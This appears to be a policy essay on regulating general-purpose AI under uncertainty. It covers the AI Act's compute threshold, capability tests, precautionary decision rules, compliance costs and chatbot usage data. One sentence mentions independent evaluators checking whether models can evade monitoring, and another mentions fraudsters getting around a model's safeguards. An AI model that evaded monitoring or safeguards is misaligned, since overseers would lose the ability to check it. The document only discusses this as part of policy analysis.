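The weakness of the use-based position is that the cause of a harm may lie in the model, where the deployer can't see it. A small recruitment firm that rents a model online has no access to its training data and little ability to test it for bias. Before the Act was final, researchers including Timnit Gebru and Sarah Myers West argued in a policy brief that Europe should regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not exempt the original developers. The Mozilla Foundation reported that 57 other people and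 organisations signed the brief.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a regulator that looks only at applications might miss a danger. A model acquires its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. For example, the training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children. By the time a regulator finds this ability in one application, thousands of others may have it too.

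Schwab and colleagues studied the rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. Prohibitions there cover what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually must wait for harm. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Rules for uses also work best when there is a deployer to regulate, such as an employer, which can be located, answers to a regulator and has a reputation to protect. Someone at home who asks a chatbot for help with malware won't comply with requirements such as impact assessments, and only the company that runs the chatbot is in a position to stop them.

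Wang and colleagues accept some of this. They note that responsibility is hard to assign because many companies help build and run general-purpose AI, and they want regulation to cover the whole chain that leads to a harm. A use-based law can therefore put duties on developers. The AI Act already requires developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. This helps deployers who can understand it, but it doesn't replace testing the model.

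### Classifying by capability

A regulator can justify imposing duties on a developer by what its model can do, without predicting how people will use it. If a model cannot write working malware, no one can use it for that, so capability tests may show the limits of the possible harm even when the probability of misuse is unknown.

Suppose tests show that the model in the numerical example could do a quarter as much damage as assumed, or ten times as much. In either case, the range of probabilities stays at 0.02 to 0.30.

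| Possible damage | Loss in the standard tier | Loss in the high tier | Switching point | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 75 | 10 | 0.381 | Standard on every estimate |
| As in the example | 300 | 40 | 0.133 | Depends on the estimate |
| Ten times as much | 3,000 | 400 | 0.015 | High on every estimate |

In the top and bottom rows, the switching point lies outside the range, so the regulator doesn't need to know how often people will misuse the model. This is a strong argument for finding out what a model can do before debating how to treat ignorance of its uses. It also explains why the right answer may differ between a weak chatbot and the most powerful models, even if both are equally general.

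### The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

Chapter V of the AI Act classifies the most powerful models by capability. It applies extra duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers).

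According to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), the provider must then notify the European Commission without delay. The provider can argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model it has not been notified about, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It looks at features such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), the training data and the model's level of autonomy. It can also update the computation threshold.

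Article 55 adds extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Providers can do all of this without knowing every use of the model, so these duties suit general-purpose AI better than the duties for high-risk systems do.

This is a strict default that the provider has to rebut, much like the one the Future of Life Institute wanted for general-purpose systems. But it depends on a measurement and leaves out most models. It also leaves out chatbots and other systems built on these models, which may fall into none of the strict tiers. Carey calls this a blind spot because people encounter the danger through systems.

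Carey's more basic objection is that "systemic risk" in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread from one institution to another, as in the 2008 crisis, and economists have studied many cases. The systemic risks of AI are more speculative and range from damage to infrastructure to the erosion of democracy. The Act also drops the graded tiers it uses for systems and classifies models only by whether they carry systemic risk. Carey still wants regulation, but he thinks this leaves companies to decide much of what the risk consists of.

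If he is right, Europe has already accepted part of the case for treating ignorance as a reason for caution, though it doesn't describe it that way. But Article 51 presumes that a great deal of computation produces capabilities great enough to make ignorance dangerous. It doesn't apply to a model merely because its uses are unknown. A small general-purpose model has just as many unforeseen uses and normally stays below the computation threshold.

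### Computation and algorithmic progress

That presumption is getting weaker, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers including staff at Epoch AI, estimates the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The trend may not be so steady, but even if it were much slower, a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

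In December 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released figures that support this concern. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that rapid algorithmic progress has made computation an insufficient guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

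Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, so the law could miss them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company had supported 10^26 as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. The figures do not show that any of the models fell below Europe's threshold, which is already 10^25, and the largest models may have used more than 10^26.

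A lower compute threshold covers more capable models, but also more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what the leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that smaller companies would bear costs that their richer competitors can easily afford. Anthropic's proposal partly avoids this problem by applying the threshold only to large developers.

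Computation still has the advantage that a developer can measure and forecast it before training ends. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, then testing those models' capabilities to decide whether they need extra safeguards. They think a limit on risk itself would be better in principle, like the American aviation rules that allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to rely on such a limit, and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit mainly to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous. It could also inform a decision directly, but only as one consideration among several.

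### What capability tests miss

Capability tests also have problems. A hiring tool is fairly simple to evaluate in principle. The evaluator holds back some past cases with known outcomes and counts how many the tool gets right. As Wang and colleagues explain, a general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators use collections of sample questions to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. The results are often weak evidence of how well the model does a real job.

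It is also unclear what a capability score measures. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree means the same increase in temperature. Each measure tracks something related to capability, so a small rise in a score could reflect a large change in what the model can do, or the reverse. A regulator who sets a limit at 80% on a test has no guarantee that a model scoring 79% is safe.

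Tests are also failing to keep up with AI capabilities. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Under Anthropic's proposal, as Radar Digital describes it, independent evaluators with access to a company's internal work would examine what its models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new models.

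Even a good test covers only the dangers someone thought to test for. Nobody would have tested GPT-3 for an ability its developers did not expect. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, because the evaluators may have run the wrong test or run it badly.

In the numerical example, suppose tests suggest that a model could do only a quarter of the usual damage, and the probability of harmful use is 0.10. The standard tier is then better by 29.5. But if the tests have missed an ability that makes the damage ten times the usual amount, the high tier is better by 224. The standard tier remains the better choice only if the chance that the tests missed such an ability is below about 12%. To classify the model by capability, the regulator still has to estimate that chance, and cannot get it from a clean test result.

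## Does caution favour only the stricter tier?

The case for the high tier assumes that strict duties are safe and that their downside is known. In the numerical example, they waste 40 if the use is benign, and the only uncertainty is how likely harmful use is. In practice, strict duties can also do damage that nobody can measure in advance, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool off the market. Once a regulator counts such losses, it is less obvious which tier is the cautious one.

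### The paralysis objection

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, and the principle therefore forbids them all. For example, a government that blocks genetically modified crops because of an unknown hazard may deprive poor people of cheap and nutritious food.

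Strict duties on AI can create risks too. In *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) asks how providers of high-risk systems are supposed to issue security patches without delay while complying with the conformity assessment rules. If the rules delay a patch, attackers have longer to exploit the flaw. A strong precautionary principle would then count against both the high tier and the standard one.

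This objection doesn't apply to maxmin expected utility, because a regulator can always compare two worst cases, however bad both of them are.

Bewley's rule, which requires every prior to agree, can leave the regulator without a ranking. Adding estimates can only break agreement, so the more conscientiously regulators list their doubts, the less they can rank. This paralysis comes from requiring unanimity, not from pessimism.

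### When the lost benefits are uncertain

Maxmin always gives an answer, but it depends on which unknowns the regulator counts. Suppose strict duties might also eliminate benefits worth anywhere from 0 to 60, on top of the costs already in the example. For instance, developers might abandon related products. This loss would be the same whether the original product's use turned out harmful or benign.

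| Probability of harmful use | Standard tier | High tier, no further loss | High tier, further loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92 | 58 | −2 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| 0.30 | −20 | 30 | −30 |

The high tier's worst case is now −30, compared with −20 for the standard tier, so maxmin now favours the standard tier. Minimax regret also switches to the standard tier, because the high tier's largest regret is 94, at a probability of 0.02 and a further loss of 60, while the standard tier's is still 50. α-maxmin favours the standard tier whatever the weight on the worst case, because its best and worst cases are now both better than the high tier's.

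The regulator has learned nothing new about harmful use, and the range of probabilities is still 0.02 to 0.30. The maxmin choice changes once the possible further loss exceeds 50, and the minimax regret choice changes once it exceeds 16.

Supporters of the high tier might respond that a scandal under the standard tier could damage public trust in useful AI, a loss of anywhere from 0 to 20. The standard tier's worst case would then be −40, and maxmin would again favour the high tier. A company could answer with another lost benefit, and so on. Whoever decides which unknowns to include in the calculation therefore has a good deal of control over the result.

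Sunstein thinks people tend to draw up one-sided lists. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a new harm bothers them more than a benefit that never arrives. They often assume that nature is benign and new technology dangerous, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. Interested parties also use the principle. European farmers, for example, have invoked precaution against American competitors, who are much more likely to grow genetically modified crops. But Sunstein also cites a collection of case studies in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers such as asbestos.

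If the unknowns have limits, a regulator can sometimes use breakeven analysis, which means working out how large an unknown would have to be to change the decision. Sunstein's example is a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall. In the tier example, the high tier is better only if the further loss is less than 300*p* − 40. This limit is 50 at a probability of 0.30 and 8 at 0.16. At the experts' estimate of 0.10 it is negative, so the standard tier is better even without a further loss. Anyone who favours the high tier therefore needs a view about the lost benefits as well as misuse.

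### Catastrophic harm and proportionate measures

Defenders of the precautionary principle often reply that it should cover only catastrophic or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, applies it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats the declaration as the definitive statement of the principle's weak form. He contrasts it with a "super-strong" form that would forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, the super-strong form requires complete certainty, which is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use.

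The restriction does make the maxmin result more stable. If harmful use did ten times as much damage as in the example, the standard tier's worst case would be −830. The high tier's would be −138, even after a further loss of 60, so ordinary lost benefits could no longer reverse the result.

But losing some benefits might also be catastrophic, for example if strict duties delayed a tool that could help stop a pandemic. It is also easy to misjudge which technologies belong in this category. Sunstein observes that earlier writers offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date. The restriction would also leave out most general-purpose products, as Gardiner's conditions for maximin would.

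Another reply is that precautions should be proportionate. The Rio Declaration calls only for "cost-effective measures", which Kaivanto takes to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs. In the example, suppose the regulator let providers issue urgent patches before documenting them, and this and similar changes limited the further loss to 40. The high tier's worst case would then be −10, and maxmin would favour it again. Minimax regret would favour it only if the further loss were limited to less than 16. Proportionality therefore gives the regulator a target when designing the duties, but it requires some idea of how large the loss could be.

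### Weighing both kinds of error

Kaivanto goes further and includes both errors, wrongly blocking a harmless technology and wrongly allowing a harmful one, in a single calculation. He starts from the dispute between supporters of the precautionary principle and supporters of the *innovation principle*. Since 2013 an industry group has promoted the innovation principle in the European Union, asking lawmakers to assess and address how every proposal affects innovation. Some advocates want it to replace precaution.

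In their strongest forms, the two principles are incompatible because each gives one value absolute priority. Kaivanto argues that in their weak forms, both require the regulator to consider the losses from both errors. They then lead to different decisions only when those losses differ.

His model comes from signal detection theory, which describes how to make a decision from imperfect evidence. The strength of the evidence is a ratio, namely how many times likelier the evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. The regulator should intervene when this ratio exceeds a threshold:

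threshold = (P(harmless) / P(harmful)) × (cost of wrongly blocking / cost of wrongly allowing)

In the tier example, placing a benign use in the high tier causes a loss of 40, and placing a harmful use in the standard tier causes a loss of 260. If the probability of harmful use is 0.10, the threshold is 9 × 40/260, or about 1.4. Evidence that favours neither conclusion has a ratio of 1, which is below the threshold, so the product goes in the standard tier. If the probability is 0.30, the threshold falls to about 0.36, and the product goes in the high tier unless the evidence points fairly clearly towards benign use.

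Lost benefits raise the threshold of evidence for the high tier. If strict duties are certain to forfeit a further 60 in benefits, the loss from wrongly imposing them is 100 and the loss from wrongly omitting them is 200. The threshold at a probability of 0.10 then rises from 1.4 to 4.5. The regulator needs stronger evidence of harm, but strong enough evidence would still justify the high tier.

Kaivanto compares the possible results to traffic lights. If the threshold is so low that almost no evidence could prevent intervention, the weak precautionary principle applies and the regulator should intervene now. If the threshold is so high that almost no evidence could justify intervention, the weak innovation principle applies and the technology should go ahead. Between these extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor.

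The quality of the evidence also matters. Suppose each product gets a test score, and the scores of harmful and benign products follow bell curves of equal width. If the averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, a regulator using the threshold of 1.4 would put about 6% of harmful products and 4% of benign ones in the high tier, leaving nearly all products out of it. With averages two standard deviations apart, the figures would be 80% and 12%.

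The regulator must also choose a specific measure before calculating anything, because each measure has its own side effects. Kaivanto gives the example of phasing out CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The regulator has to count such effects whether or not the original danger turns out to be real.

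The framework answers the paralysis objection because it accounts for risks on both sides and still produces a recommendation. It helps less with ambiguity, because the formula requires a probability of harm. Kaivanto also acknowledges that interest groups will dispute the costs.

He argues that general-purpose models have such open-ended uses that nobody can list all the possible interventions and the consequences of getting them wrong. He therefore thinks the framework can support regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, for particular applications but not for the underlying models. If he is right, a regulator can weigh the two errors fairly well for a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model, but not for the model itself. This favours classification by use, at least where the deployer can control the danger.

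### The cost of high-risk duties

Estimates of what the AI Act's high-risk duties cost vary widely. The low figures are official and date from 2021. According to a cost table published with *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board), meeting the requirements would initially cost €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. If the recurring costs are annual, the first year would cost €14,000 to €22,500. The European Commission estimated the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million.

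The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, arrived at a very different total, predicting that by 2025 the Act would cost more than €10 billion a year and reduce European investment in AI by 20%. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called these costs largely overstated, because the strict duties apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS (2021) made the same objection. Its researchers had worked on the cost study, in which they assumed that 10% of AI systems would bear the compliance costs, in line with the Commission's expectation of 5% to 15%.

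The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures that providers must keep. These can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the think tank's Ben Mueller said he had included them. Commission staff said they had left them out because most companies making AI already had such systems. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but it is less likely for a new company with five employees.

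A more recent industry estimate is about 40 to 60 times the Commission's recurring cost per application. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts the annual operating cost at €300,000, mostly for certification. The association represents companies that would have to pay, and the two figures may not cover the same work.

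In its case for the 2026 amendments, the European Commission has since warned that missing standards, guidance and compliance tools could make compliance significantly more expensive. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws, so little can be inferred from it about the AI Act. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so all of these figures are forecasts.

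The forecasts can still show when the example's waste of 40 out of 100 is realistic. A first-year cost of €22,500 is 40% of the benefit only if the product is worth about €56,000 to society that year. Even a cost of €300,000 reaches 40% only if the product is worth €750,000. Paperwork alone could therefore cause a small product to fail, but it would be a minor expense for a popular chatbot. To justify 40% for a major product, critics would have to show that strict duties also cause long delays or remove valuable features.

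A strict default for general-purpose AI would also weaken the Commission's best reply to its critics. The official total is low because most AI systems stay out of the high-risk category. If every general-purpose system started in that category, more providers would have to comply or prove they qualified for an exemption.

The high-risk label may deter companies even if an exemption is available. DIHK says that many small and medium-sized companies fear they lack the resources and expertise to comply, and that the order of the rules makes this worse, because the rules first presume that AI used for a listed purpose is high-risk and only then offer the exemption. DIHK represents businesses and gives no count of abandoned projects, but it identifies a deterrent effect that estimates of compliance spending leave out.

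### App developers and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an earlier European law, provides some evidence about products that disappear or never launch. It took effect in May 2018, gave people new rights over their personal data and put new duties on the companies that use it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. They recorded when each app appeared and vanished, and estimated its usage from the number of user ratings.

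About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, about 1.1 million more apps left than would have at the earlier rate. Most of the departing apps were little used, and together they accounted for only about 3% of usage.

The fall in new apps may have mattered more. After the law took effect, the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The share of total usage going to new apps fell almost as much, by 45%, and Janßen and colleagues infer that many of the missing apps would have been popular. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, they would have dropped the weakest ideas, and users would have lost little. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate the long-run loss to consumers at 32% of the value they get from apps. This estimate does not count the value of better privacy,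 although the share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. The GDPR affected developers around the world, so the researchers could not compare the Play Store with a similar market that the law did not affect. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. This might mean that the law had a global effect, or that something else caused apps to disappear everywhere.

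Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was responsible for much of the decline. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first large removal of outdated apps. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse. The researchers accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but conclude that the study probably overestimates the GDPR's effect on exits.

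This is a strong objection to the figures for apps that left. It is less convincing for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's policies cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law therefore probably discouraged some new products, though a maturing app market could account for part of the fall.

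The comparison fits small products built on general-purpose models better than it fits the models themselves, which come from a much smaller number of large developers. Even taken at face value, a loss of 32% is less than the 40% that strict duties already waste in the tier example. The study is therefore a reason to take lost products seriously, but it doesn't show that a further loss of 60 is realistic.

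### Benefits lost to delay

Current business use gives only a rough idea of the benefits that strict duties on general-purpose AI might prevent. In a 2026 survey cited by DIHK, 41% of German companies already using AI expected it to strongly improve their productivity. These are expectations rather than measured gains, and they come from companies that had chosen to adopt AI. The figure also covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on general-purpose models.

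The loss also depends on how long a product stays useful. If a benign product brings its 100 units of benefit evenly over five years, a one-year delay that shortens its useful life loses 20 units. If it brings the same 100 units over two years, before a better model replaces it, the delay loses 50. General-purpose models go out of date quickly, so a slow approval process could waste much of a model's value even if the paperwork were cheap. But users who can keep working with an earlier model in the meantime lose only the improvement the new one would have brought.

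## How unknown are the uses?

People who call the uses of general-purpose AI unknown may mean that nobody knows how common a use is, or that some uses haven't been thought of. For example, regulators know that criminals use chatbots to write fraudulent emails, but they don't have a good figure for how often. More data could reduce that kind of ambiguity. A use nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, because nobody collects data on it. The difference matters because the main decision rules for unknown probabilities assume a complete list of possibilities.

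### Why the rules need a complete list

With maxmin, the smooth model and robust Bayesian analysis, the regulator calculates each option's expected value under every plausible prior. The calculation leaves out any outcome the regulator hasn't listed, because that outcome has neither a value nor a probability. Widening the range of priors doesn't add the missing outcomes. Raising the upper limit on *p* from 0.30 to 0.50 allows for more of the harm the regulator already has in mind, but not for a much larger harm or one that strict duties fail to prevent.

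The numerical example has this difficulty too. Every use is either harmful or benign, including the ones nobody has thought of, but the regulator based −300 and −40 on familiar harms. The value for an unlisted harmful use could be completely different.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, cite a result by the economist Asen Kochov about people who know that their view of the possibilities may be incomplete. These people hold a set of priors, which they update as their view becomes more precise. This gives some support to a regulator who widens the range for *p* because the list of uses may have gaps, though the regulator would still need a reason to stop at 0.30 and not 0.60.

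### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Karni and Vierø describe a kind of learning in which people discover new possibilities, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning evidence rules possibilities out. One of their examples is from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but had no idea that one contributed to the other. Surprises with AI could easily be of this kind, with a known product causing a known harm in a way nobody foresaw.

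Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how people rank options that differ only in the old possibilities. It follows that a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so their relative likelihoods stay the same:

π₁(s) / π₁(t) = π₀(s) / π₀(t)

Here *s* and *t* are any two of the old possibilities, π₀ is their probability before the discovery and π₁ their probability after it. Suppose a regulator gives benign use a probability of 0.90 and harmful use 0.10, then learns of a new use and gives it 0.05. The first two probabilities fall to 0.855 and 0.095, but their ratio is still nine to one. If the new use is worth −1,000 in the standard tier and −200 in the high tier, the standard tier's expected value drops from 60 to 7, and the high tier's from 50 to 37.5.

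The theory doesn't supply the 0.05. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the rule applies only after the discovery, and a legislature has to choose a default tier before then.

The old ratio probably should not stay fixed either. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. A regulator who learns that fraudsters have found an unexpected way around a model's safeguards should probably also raise the estimate for the frauds already on the list. The paper separates expanding the list from ordinary updating on evidence, and the old ratios are sure to hold only if there is no evidence to update on.

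### A value for "none of the above"

People who have been surprised before usually expect to be surprised again. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) acknowledge that their earlier model leaves this out, because people in it treat every new list of outcomes as complete. Their later model adds an outcome called "none of the above", with its own probability and utility.

Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for some time and either works or fails. The other is newly approved and did better in tests, but it might have side effects that nobody has imagined. Whether a patient should take the new medicine depends partly on the utility they assign to such unimagined outcomes, labelled "none of the above". That utility is low for someone who fears the unknown and higher for someone who finds it exciting.

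Strict duties resemble the older medicine if testing before release makes surprises less likely. Suppose the chance of an unlisted outcome is 3% in the standard tier and 1% in the high tier, and that *p* is 0.10 otherwise. If the unlisted outcome is worth *u*, the tiers are worth:

- Standard tier: 0.97 × 60 + 0.03*u* = 58.2 + 0.03*u*
- High tier: 0.99 × 50 + 0.01*u* = 49.5 + 0.01*u*

They tie when *u* is −435. The regulator should choose the high tier only if the unknown outcome is worse than that, and therefore much worse than the familiar harm at −300.

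In this theory, *u* comes from the chooser's attitude, so two regulators with the same evidence could disagree about it without either being mistaken. More discoveries might not make them agree. Karni and Vierø observe that exploring the Earth left less to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA made scientists realise how much they still didn't know. Nobody can say in advance which example a new AI capability will resemble.

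### Precaution based on past surprises

Economists have also tried to base precaution on experience instead of fear. Grant and Quiggin show in an early paper that in standard logical models of belief, a person cannot believe that there are possibilities they are unaware of. They argue that past experience can still support this belief. Someone whose plans have often gone wrong for unforeseen reasons has grounds to expect more unforeseen problems, but not to assign them a probability.

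This gives a regulator a reason to treat the general-purpose model differently from the invoice-sorting tool, and the reason doesn't depend on the width of a range. Long experience suggests that the list of things an invoice sorter can do is practically complete, while experience with general-purpose models suggests that the list of things they can do is incomplete.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only known risks will be biased towards poorly understood options. In their main example, a decision-maker can approve a project, reject it, or first pay for a study that would reveal any serious hazard. Someone who assumes the known hazards are the only ones sees no point in the study and approves the project.

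Grant and Quiggin consider two rules for someone who expects surprises. Under the *strong form* of the precautionary principle, the decision-maker excludes every plan open to unfavourable surprises, provided there is a secure alternative such as rejecting the project. This also excludes studying the project first, since paying for a study and then rejecting the project is worse than rejecting it straight away. Under the *modified form*, a plan is acceptable if it includes a fallback that limits the loss.

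Suppose approval looks worth 60, rejection is worth 0 and the study costs 10. A decision-maker who pays for the study nets 50 if it finds nothing new, and loses 10 if it reveals a serious hazard and the project stops. Paying for the study is better on average than rejecting the project immediately if the chance of a bad surprise is below five sixths. Grant and Quiggin prove that, with a suitable fallback, the modified form always does better than the strong form if a bad surprise is less likely than not.

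Grant and Quiggin then divide the roles between a company, which receives the benefit and pays for the study, and a regulator, which also counts the damage to the public. If the regulator approves projects without a study, the company has no reason to pay for one, because the results can only hurt its application. If the regulator requires a study, the company has a reason to look for hazards. They conclude that precaution is best understood here as a burden of proof on the company.

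The argument supports a duty to look for hazards before release more clearly than it supports all the requirements of the high tier. It works only if there is a secure alternative, and the high tier isn't one, because a model placed in it could still do damage through an unlisted use. The premise that most surprises are unpleasant is also less convincing for general-purpose AI than for a pesticide. A pesticide's maker already knows its main benefit, so the remaining surprises are mostly bad. Nobody knows all the benefits of a general-purpose model, and some of its surprises have been useful, such as GPT-3's ability to write simple programs.

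### The residual state

Dominitz and Manski use a degree of membership to measure how fully a possibility belongs on the list. They also assign a degree of membership to an unlabelled *residual state*, which covers whatever the list leaves out. Nobody can know what an option would be worth in a state that nobody can describe, so the decision-maker only sets limits on how much better one option could be than another if that state occurred.

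Dominitz and Manski give an example from research on American monetary policy. Two economists modelled the central bank from 1960 onwards as if it were weighing three theories of the economy, although two of the theories did not yet exist in 1960. The economists gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more appropriate to treat them as part of a residual state.

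They illustrate the precautionary principle with a choice between two options. One is better on the listed possibilities but open to unpleasant surprises, and the other is safe. We can treat the standard tier as the first option and the high tier as the safe one. If the residual state occurs, the high tier is better by at least *l* and at most *h*. The residual state has degree of membership *m*.

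Suppose, as before, that *p* is 0.02 in an optimistic report, which has a degree of 1, and 0.30 in a pessimistic one, which has a degree of 0.6. Dominitz and Manski use two criteria. The first adds up each option's welfare across the possibilities, weighted by degree. The second compares the options' largest weighted regrets.

| Criterion | Result on the listed possibilities | The high tier wins if |
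|---|---|---|
| Weighted welfare | Standard tier, by 34 − 0.6 × 50 = 4 | *m* × *l* is more than 4 |
| Weighted minimax regret | Standard tier, with a largest regret of 30 against 34 | *m* × *h* is more than 34 |

Suppose *m* is 0.1 and, in the residual state, strict duties would do no harm and might prevent a loss of up to 400. The standard tier's largest weighted regret rises to 40, so the high tier is better under minimax regret. Under weighted welfare, the regulator can't rank the tiers, because the residual state might add anything from 0 to 40 to the high tier's score. To choose the high tier, the regulator would have to know that strict duties were worth at least 40 against a danger nobody can describe. A large possible loss is therefore enough to justify precaution under minimax regret but not under weighted welfare.

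The illustration assumes that the safe option does no worse than the other in the residual state. Dominitz and Manski have climate policy in mind, where rapid emission cuts may be the safe option if warming exceeds every forecast. The assumption is questionable for AI because strict duties could block a valuable use that nobody has thought of. If the resulting loss could be as high as 600, the high tier's largest weighted regret would be 60, and the regulator would choose the standard tier.

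Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose *m*. The result under minimax regret changes when *m* passes 0.085, assuming no harm from strict duties and a possible saving of 400, and it isn't obvious how anyone would defend 0.09 over 0.08. The limits are easier to argue about because evidence of what a model can do is relevant to them. Dominitz and Manski plan to test whether real decision-makers find the approach useful.

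### What people use chatbots for

How much this matters depends on how many uses are missing from the list. The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI, which says more than a billion people use ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Automated classifiers sort the messages after identifying details are removed, and OpenAI says its researchers don't see the raw text.

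An earlier OpenAI study found that most ChatGPT use falls into a few familiar categories. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the study covered 1.58 million messages drawn at random from over 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and looking for information for 21.3%, nearly 78% in all. Work use was similarly concentrated. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that about 81% of work messages involved either handling information or making decisions, giving advice and solving problems.

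These figures show that most uses are ordinary, but they reveal little about *p*, because the categories describe topics, not harm. "Writing" includes both letters of condolence and fraudulent emails. The list is also designed to cover every message. Under the instructions for OpenAI's topic classifier, reposted by cipherself in *openai classifier prompts*, a message whose purpose is clear but not on the list gets the label "other". A completely new kind of misuse could end up there, or under a familiar heading such as writing.

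Rare misuse is hard to find even in a very large sample. If one message in a million served a particular harmful purpose, a random sample of 1.58 million messages would miss it about one time in five. Yet if one in a million ChatGPT users had that purpose, that would be about a thousand people.

The OpenAI data also leave out a lot of activity. They cover individual accounts, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that they exclude its business and education products and its coding tool, Codex. They also can't include the use of other developers' open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without any company seeing what they do. People who want to avoid detection have a good reason to use those models, so harmful uses are probably more common in the missing activity than in the data.

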